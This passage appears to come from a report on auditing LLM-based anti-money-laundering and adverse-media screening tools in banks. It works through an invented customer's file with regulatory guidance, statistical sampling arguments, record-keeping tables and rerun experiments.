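| UK model-risk principles | Guidance | Supervisor and internal validator | Inventory, documentation and validation | No |
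| Singapore's anti-money-laundering notice | Law | Supervisor | Screening results and the bank's assessment | Possibly, for the assessment |
| Singapore's proposed AI guidelines | Proposed guidance | Supervisor | Inventory, risk grading and tests | No |
| Hong Kong's AI principles | Guidance | Supervisor and auditor | Audit logs and documentation | No |
| Wolfsberg Group guidance | Industry guidance | The bank's own quality reviewers | A reason for every reviewed alert and a traceable system | For the reason, but not for traceability |

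### Testing results instead of explanations

Supervisors could ask firms to prove that a tool works and worry less about why it works. The best-known argument for this comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that helps supervisors around the world. In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues argue that model-risk rules often demand explainability indirectly, by expecting banks to understand, document and validate their models. Existing methods such as SHAP may not meet that demand, because their explanations can be inaccurate or unstable and they are difficult to apply to large language models. A supervisor who strictly enforced these rules would then have to forbid a model even if it performed better than the one it replaced.

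Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest letting banks trade some explainability for performance if they manage the risks through safeguards such as data governance, monitoring and human oversight. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict their use or set a floor that limits how far a model can lower the requirement.

A floor would suit screening well. A bank could let a language model escalate any alert but never let it discount one where the dates of birth agree. This limit would work even if nobody understood the model, but the model could no longer clear innocent customers who share a listed person's date of birth.

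A true explanation also doesn't make a decision right. When the Wolfsberg Group's date-of-birth rule discounts a news alert, the recorded reason is faithful because the rule did close the alert. But if a newspaper or a clerk had mistyped the year, the rule would discard a true match. Huyut's policy treats some one-year differences as minor for this reason. Testing the rule on known matches with typing errors would expose this weakness, but reading its explanations would not.

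Outcome tests have their own weakness when errors are rare. Suppose a bank checks *n* randomly chosen discounts and finds no mistakes. The highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

With 300 files, the upper limit *p* is about 1%. If the tool discounts 100,000 alerts a year, as many as 1,000 of them could still be wrong. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 files. Planting known matches is a more efficient way to measure missed matches, because each planted file can reveal a miss, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the planted names resemble real ones.

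Banks also often don't know the correct outcome. A bank rarely learns whether a customer it reported was laundering money. If it turns Keller away, it never sees how she would have used the account, so a wrongful refusal produces no evidence against the tool. If the bank measures outcomes only among customers it accepted, it can't count these wrongful refusals, though it will find some criminals it let in.

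A miss rate cannot replace the reasons a lender owes an applicant under Regulation B. Even if a lender proved that its tool is right 99% of the time, an applicant would still need to know whether her case is in the other 1%. Outcome testing is therefore much more useful to supervisors and validators, who judge a tool across thousands of files, than to customers.

Supervisors could also apply outcome tests to the reasons a tool gives. For a sample of files, specialists would establish whether the customer is the person in the article and how the case ended. The bank would then count how often its tool stated both correctly. Court records and dates of birth can often establish these facts, so the test avoids most of the problems with missing outcomes. It measures source support and part of completeness, and it doesn't require a theory of how the model works. A lender that must give an applicant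 the real reason would still have to rerun the file.

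## Auditing one screening file from start to finish

An auditor can rerun Marta Keller's file only if the bank kept everything that went into it. Suppose the bank refused her an account in March 2026 and the auditor opens the file in November. By then web pages may have changed, the analyst may have left, and the vendor may have replaced the model.

Auditing standards already contain a test for whether a record is good enough. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, requires auditors of financial statements to document their work so that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand the procedures, results and significant judgements. Spoken explanations can clarify the documents but cannot replace them. *AS 1215*, from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of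 listed American companies, sets almost the same test, and an amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026.

Both standards govern the auditor's own papers, so they don't bind a bank's screening team. The test still suits a screening file, because a competent stranger should be able to follow the file from the customer's name to the refusal. The FRC also warns that documentation prepared after the work is likely to be less accurate, which is especially true of explanations from a language model. If the auditor prompts the model in November to explain the 0.72 it gave Keller in March, it will generate a new explanation, because it retains nothing from the earlier run.

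### What the file has to contain

The details in the middle column are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Item | In Keller's file | What the auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers searched | Her name only, although the bank had her date of birth | Whether the search could separate her from namesakes |
| Queries and time | One query, 3 March 2026, 10:14 | Whether the tool looked for an outcome to the case |
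| Every result, with a reason for each one dropped | Nine results: four kept, five dropped | Whether the tool discarded relevant evidence |
| Stored text of each page, with a hash | D1 to D4 | Whether the pages supported the justification in March |
| Passages given to the model | All of D1, D3 and D4, and part of D2 | Whether the model ignored evidence or never received it |
| Versions of the model, prompt and settings | All three recorded | Whether a rerun tests the same tool |
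| Structured assessments | Same person: yes. Stage: charge. Outcome: blank | At which step an error arose |
| Score and written scale | 0.72, with the bank's scale | Whether the score follows from the findings |
| Justification | "High risk, convicted of fraud [D1][D4]" | Whether the tool described the evidence accurately |
| Human edits and final decision | No edits, account refused | Whether the analyst corrected the tool or only approved its result |

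A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different code, so a matching hash is strong evidence that nobody has altered the stored copy. The bank should hash the text it extracted rather than the full page, because advertisements can change the page at every visit. It should also keep the hashes where screening staff cannot edit them. Otherwise someone could replace a page and its hash together.

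The table resembles the advice in the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), which covers AI tools that auditors use themselves. It suggests recording the version of the tool and model, any configuration changes, the data and prompts entered, and how the team used the output. It lets a team that runs a tool several times decide whether to document every run or only the last. This choice is too lenient for screening. If 70% of runs put Keller above a refusal threshold of 0.7, an analyst who wants to accept her and can run the file five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one lower score (1 − 0.7⁵). The bank therefore needs to keep every run.

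The file also needs to keep the original justification when an analyst edits it. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors may add to a completed file but not delete from it, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. If an analyst had overwritten "convicted" with "charged", the file would look accurate and the bank would never learn that its tool makes this mistake.

Some designs build such a record automatically. The money-laundering triage system described earlier, from *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), gives each item of evidence a source type, a timestamp and a label that controls who can see it. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the software company ChainIT, adds the version of the source, how well it matches the person, and the purposes for which the firm may use it. Its design also numbers each version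 of the firm's rules, so that a later reviewer can see which version applied to a decision.

### Reading the file

The auditor runs all the tests, starting with those that take the least effort, and continues even if one fails, because each kind of failure needs a different repair.

**Does the source exist?** The auditor recalculates the four hashes, and all match. On the live web, the blog has since deleted D4, and the newspaper has added a sentence about the acquittal to D1. An auditor who only clicked the links would have found D4 missing and wrongly blamed the tool for ignoring a sentence that was not in D1 in March.

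**Is it about this person?** D1, from May 2019, gives the accused woman's age as 41, which fits the February 1978 date of birth in Keller's passport. D3 gives a birth year of 1990 and must concern someone else, unless the register is wrong. But a matching age is weak evidence. If 30 other adults in the country are called Marta Keller and their ages are spread evenly over 60 years, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them was also 41 (1 − (59/60)³⁰). The auditor therefore records the D1 match as possible but unproven, although the tool recorded it as certain after comparing only the names.

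**Does it support each claim?** Neither D1 nor D4 reports a conviction, so the claim fails the kind of check described earlier. The structured assessments show that the model correctly labelled the case a charge after reading the pages, so the mistake arose when it wrote "convicted" in the final summary.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides deficient outputs from language models into hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. In this file, "convicted" is a distortion because it misstates a real fraud case. Assuming from a name that the customer is the accused woman is faulty reasoning. These labels are useful because a bank that recorded both errors as "hallucinations" would have little idea what to fix.

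**What did the tool leave out?** The justification omits D2 and D3, which the log of passages partly explains. The tool gave the model only the pages of D2 that list the charges, so the model did not receive the last of its six pages, which states that the court acquitted her. The five dropped results include a PDF on a court's website, which a filter rejected because of its format. The bank kept the address but no copy, and the link no longer works. The auditor can report that the tool discarded a court document, but not what it contained.

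The FRC's 2025 guidance suggests that auditors may need to document less about a research tool if they check all its outputs against the cited sources. That is reasonable when the tool only gathers background information. In Keller's case, this check would have caught the false conviction but missed the acquittal, since the tool cited only D1 and D4.

**Does the decision follow?** The global standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, IIA (2024), require auditors to identify the criteria management uses to measure whether an activity achieves its objectives. Here that includes the bank's own risk scale. Suppose it assigns 0.7 to 0.9 for a fraud conviction, 0.4 to 0.6 for an open charge, and at most 0.3 for a charge that ended in acquittal. The auditor can then compare the score with three different things:

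| Basis for the score | Range on the bank's scale | Does 0.72 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The justification: convicted | 0.7 to 0.9 | Yes |
| The structured assessments: charged, outcome unknown | 0.4 to 0.6 | No |
| The documents: charged, then acquitted | At most 0.3 | No |

The comparison with the assessments would have stopped this file before the analyst saw it, whereas a consistency check of only the justification and the score would have passed it.

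The FRC's 2026 guidance gives an example of a more easily checked tool, which helps auditors choose which contracts to examine. A language model extracts and assesses signs of risk in each contract, and an ordinary program calculates the score from those assessments using fixed weights. The auditor can see which signs each contract contained. If Keller's tool worked this way, anyone could recalculate her score from the model's assessments, although they might still be wrong.

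### Rerunning the file

The auditor now has two explanations to separate. The model may have given too little weight to the acquittal, or it may have reacted only to what it received. To find out, the auditor runs several versions of the file 20 times each, using the model, prompt and settings from March. These results are also invented:

| Change to the file | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
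| Remove D1 | 0.70 |
| Remove D1 and D4 | 0.31 |
| Remove D1, D2 and D4 | 0.09 |
| Add the page of D2 with the verdict | 0.44 |
| Add another page of D2 without the verdict, as a control | 0.72 |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.013. The fall from 0.72 to 0.70 could therefore be chance, but the larger falls could not. Removing D1 alone makes little difference because D4 repeats the charge. D2 contains a third copy, which is why the score remains at 0.31 without the other two. A letter telling Keller that the fraud reports had raised her score from 0.31 to 0.72 would therefore understate their effect, because her score would be 0.09 without any account of the charge.

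Adding the verdict lowers the score by 0.28, to 0.44, so the model uses an acquittal when it receives one. The main repair is to change how the tool selects passages. But 0.44 is above the scale's limit of 0.3 for an acquittal, so the bank also needs to correct how the model applies the scale.

The auditor saves the score and the written justification from each run, because a justification that still cited D1 after its removal would be a finding whatever the score.

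These reruns show how the documents affect the score, but not how the model works internally. The FRC accepts this kind of explanation for auditors' own tools, including approximate explanations produced after the event. Its 2026 guidance also suggests that a tool could include its chain of thought in its output to help people interpret the output. Chains of thought have the gaps described earlier, so Keller's auditor would still need the reruns.

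### Writing up the findings

The auditor's own papers must meet the same standard as the bank's file. They need to identify the file and the versions tested, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it. They must also include evidence against the auditor's conclusions, which the PCAOB explicitly requires for significant findings. In this case, the papers should mention that Keller's age fits D1, so the tool may have identified the right woman even though the evidence did not justify certainty.

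The bank's head of screening might dispute the findings by arguing that "convicted" was shorthand for "involved in a fraud case" and that the analyst understood this. Under the IIA standards, internal auditors must discuss such disagreements and let both sides explain their positions, but they need not change a result without a valid reason. They have no such reason here. The analyst opened only D1, made no edits and refused the account, so nothing in the file suggests that anyone read "convicted" as shorthand.

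### From one file to many

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few resources for evaluating AI cover both the outcomes a system produces and the process of building and using it. Keller's file reveals faults in the process, but the auditor needs a sample of files to find out how common they are. Refusals and discounts need separate samples because mistakes in them do different kinds of harm.

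Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If 2% of discounts are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains no errors is

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13.

About one audit in eight would therefore find nothing. The auditor needs 149 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. As the previous section showed, finding no errors in 300 files puts the upper limit on the error rate near 1% at 95% confidence. One error would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and two to 2.1%.

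These limits assume that the auditor recognises every mistake. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them and finds none in 300 files, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Having a second person independently review some of the files would help show how many mistakes the auditor misses.

A single random sample can also miss a problem concentrated in one group of customers. Names need particular attention, as the Turkish spellings of Arabic names in Huyut's test showed. Suppose a tool discounts 100,000 alerts in a year. Of these, 90,000 involve names originally in Latin script, and 0.1% of those discounts are wrong. The other 10,000 involve names transliterated from another script, and 5% are wrong. The overall error rate is only 0.59%, so a random sample of 300 has a 17% chance of containing no errors.

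Stratifying means sampling each group separately. With 150 files from each group, the chance of finding no errors among the transliterated names falls below one in 2,000. The auditor then has to weight the results by the size of each group. If the sample contains no errors in the larger group and eight in the smaller one, the estimated overall rate is

0.9 × 0/150 + 0.1 × 8/150 = 0.53%.

Dividing eight by 300 would give 2.7%, which is five times too high. The auditor should also report the smaller group's own rate of 5.3%, because the tool needs work there. Grouping by article language and by type of name is also useful, with types such as very common names, names with several accepted spellings, and company names.

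Even a stratified sample may be too small to catch rare but serious mistakes. Suppose 200 of the people who raised alerts really are on a sanctions list, and the tool wrongly discounts 20 of them. It misses 10% of the listed people, but these mistakes make up only 0.02% of its 100,000 discounts. A random sample of 300 discounts has a 6% chance of including at least one of them.

Seeding, or planting known cases, solves this. With 60 seeded matches, a tool that misses 10% of such cases has less than a 0.2% chance of catching them all. The auditor needs both seeds and the sample, because seeds measure how often the tool misses a true match, while the sample measures how many of its real discounts are wrong.

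The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests testing AI tools on expected cases, edge cases, diverse cases and known problems. For adverse media, the seeded test cases could include a clear conviction, a conviction that an appeal court overturned, court reports in several languages, and a person who shares a convicted fraudster's name. If the auditor also wants to test the analysts, the seeded cases have to enter their normal queue, and the auditor has to remove them before anyone reports an invented person to the authorities.

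Reruns take longer than reading, so the auditor might read 300 files and rerun 30 of them. If all 30 pass, up to 9.5% of files could still fail. Thirty reruns are enough to detect a widespread problem but not to certify the tool. The auditor should choose the 30 at random before reading any files, since picking suspicious ones would inflate the failure rate.

Another auditor should be able to reconstruct the sample. The FRC's documentation standard gives the example of a sample of shipping reports that starts at number 12345 and takes every 125th report. The equivalent record for screening is the list of alerts, the rule for dividing them into groups, and the seed used for random selection.

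### When part of the record is out of reach

A complete record contains personal information about people who have nothing to do with the customer, such as the woman in D3. Torres and colleagues want triage tools to retrieve and show only the minimum evidence necessary, but an auditor cannot test completeness without the evidence the tool ignored.

Access labels are a reasonable compromise, because the analyst would see D3 only if it mattered to the decision, but an auditor could open it later. For dropped results, the bank could delete the stored pages sooner and keep each page's address, its hash, and the reason for dropping it. If someone later finds another copy of a page, the hash can confirm that the text is identical, but nobody can recover the text from the hash alone. The bank should keep court documents longer, because Keller's case shows how much losing them can matter.

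Auditors can make the privacy problem worse by copying whole pages into their own working papers. The PCAOB standard requires auditors to keep those papers for seven years, possibly long after the bank has deleted the originals. For Keller, the auditor needs only the document identifiers, the sentences that report the charge and the acquittal, and the two birth years.

Vendors may refuse to share their prompts. The FRC recognises that audit firms may be unable to obtain some information about a third party's tool, and lets them rely on independent assurance that the tool works as intended. This assurance can help answer general questions, such as whether the vendor tests its updates, but it cannot explain Keller's score unless the assessor examined her file or similar ones.

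Being able to rerun files matters more to an auditor than reading the prompt. With the stored pages and the justification, an auditor can check sources, identity, support and omissions without the vendor's help. The reruns need only a service that accepts altered files and returns the tool's output. The auditor should mix unaltered files with altered ones so that the vendor cannot easily treat the test cases differently. Without the prompt, however, the auditor may be unable to tell why a fault occurs. If Keller's score rises when her nationality changes, the cause could be the model or an instruction the vendor wrote. An independent assessor could read the prompt under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether it contains such an instruction.

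A withdrawn model is a harder problem because no contract clause can restore it once the provider shuts it down. The FRC expects firms to keep a history of when they approved and retired each version of a tool. That history identifies the affected files but does not make them testable. A bank that uses an open-weight model can store a copy of it. Other banks need to run the tests while the model is available, for example by rerunning a random sample of one in 200 files on the day of the decision and saving the results.

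Before an update, the bank can also run a fixed set of files through the old and new versions. The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests certifying a tool again when an update materially alters its performance, and this comparison would show whether the update has done so. Repeating the comparison every month would help detect changes the provider made without giving the model a new version number.

If the bank did none of this, the auditor may have only the successor model to work with. Suppose it scores Keller's unaltered file at 0.38. Removing D1 and D4 would explain that score, not the old model's 0.72. Even if the successor also returned 0.72, it might do so for different reasons. The auditor can still report that the justification was false, that it omitted an acquittal and that the score did not follow the bank's own scale, but has to record the cause of the score as untestable.
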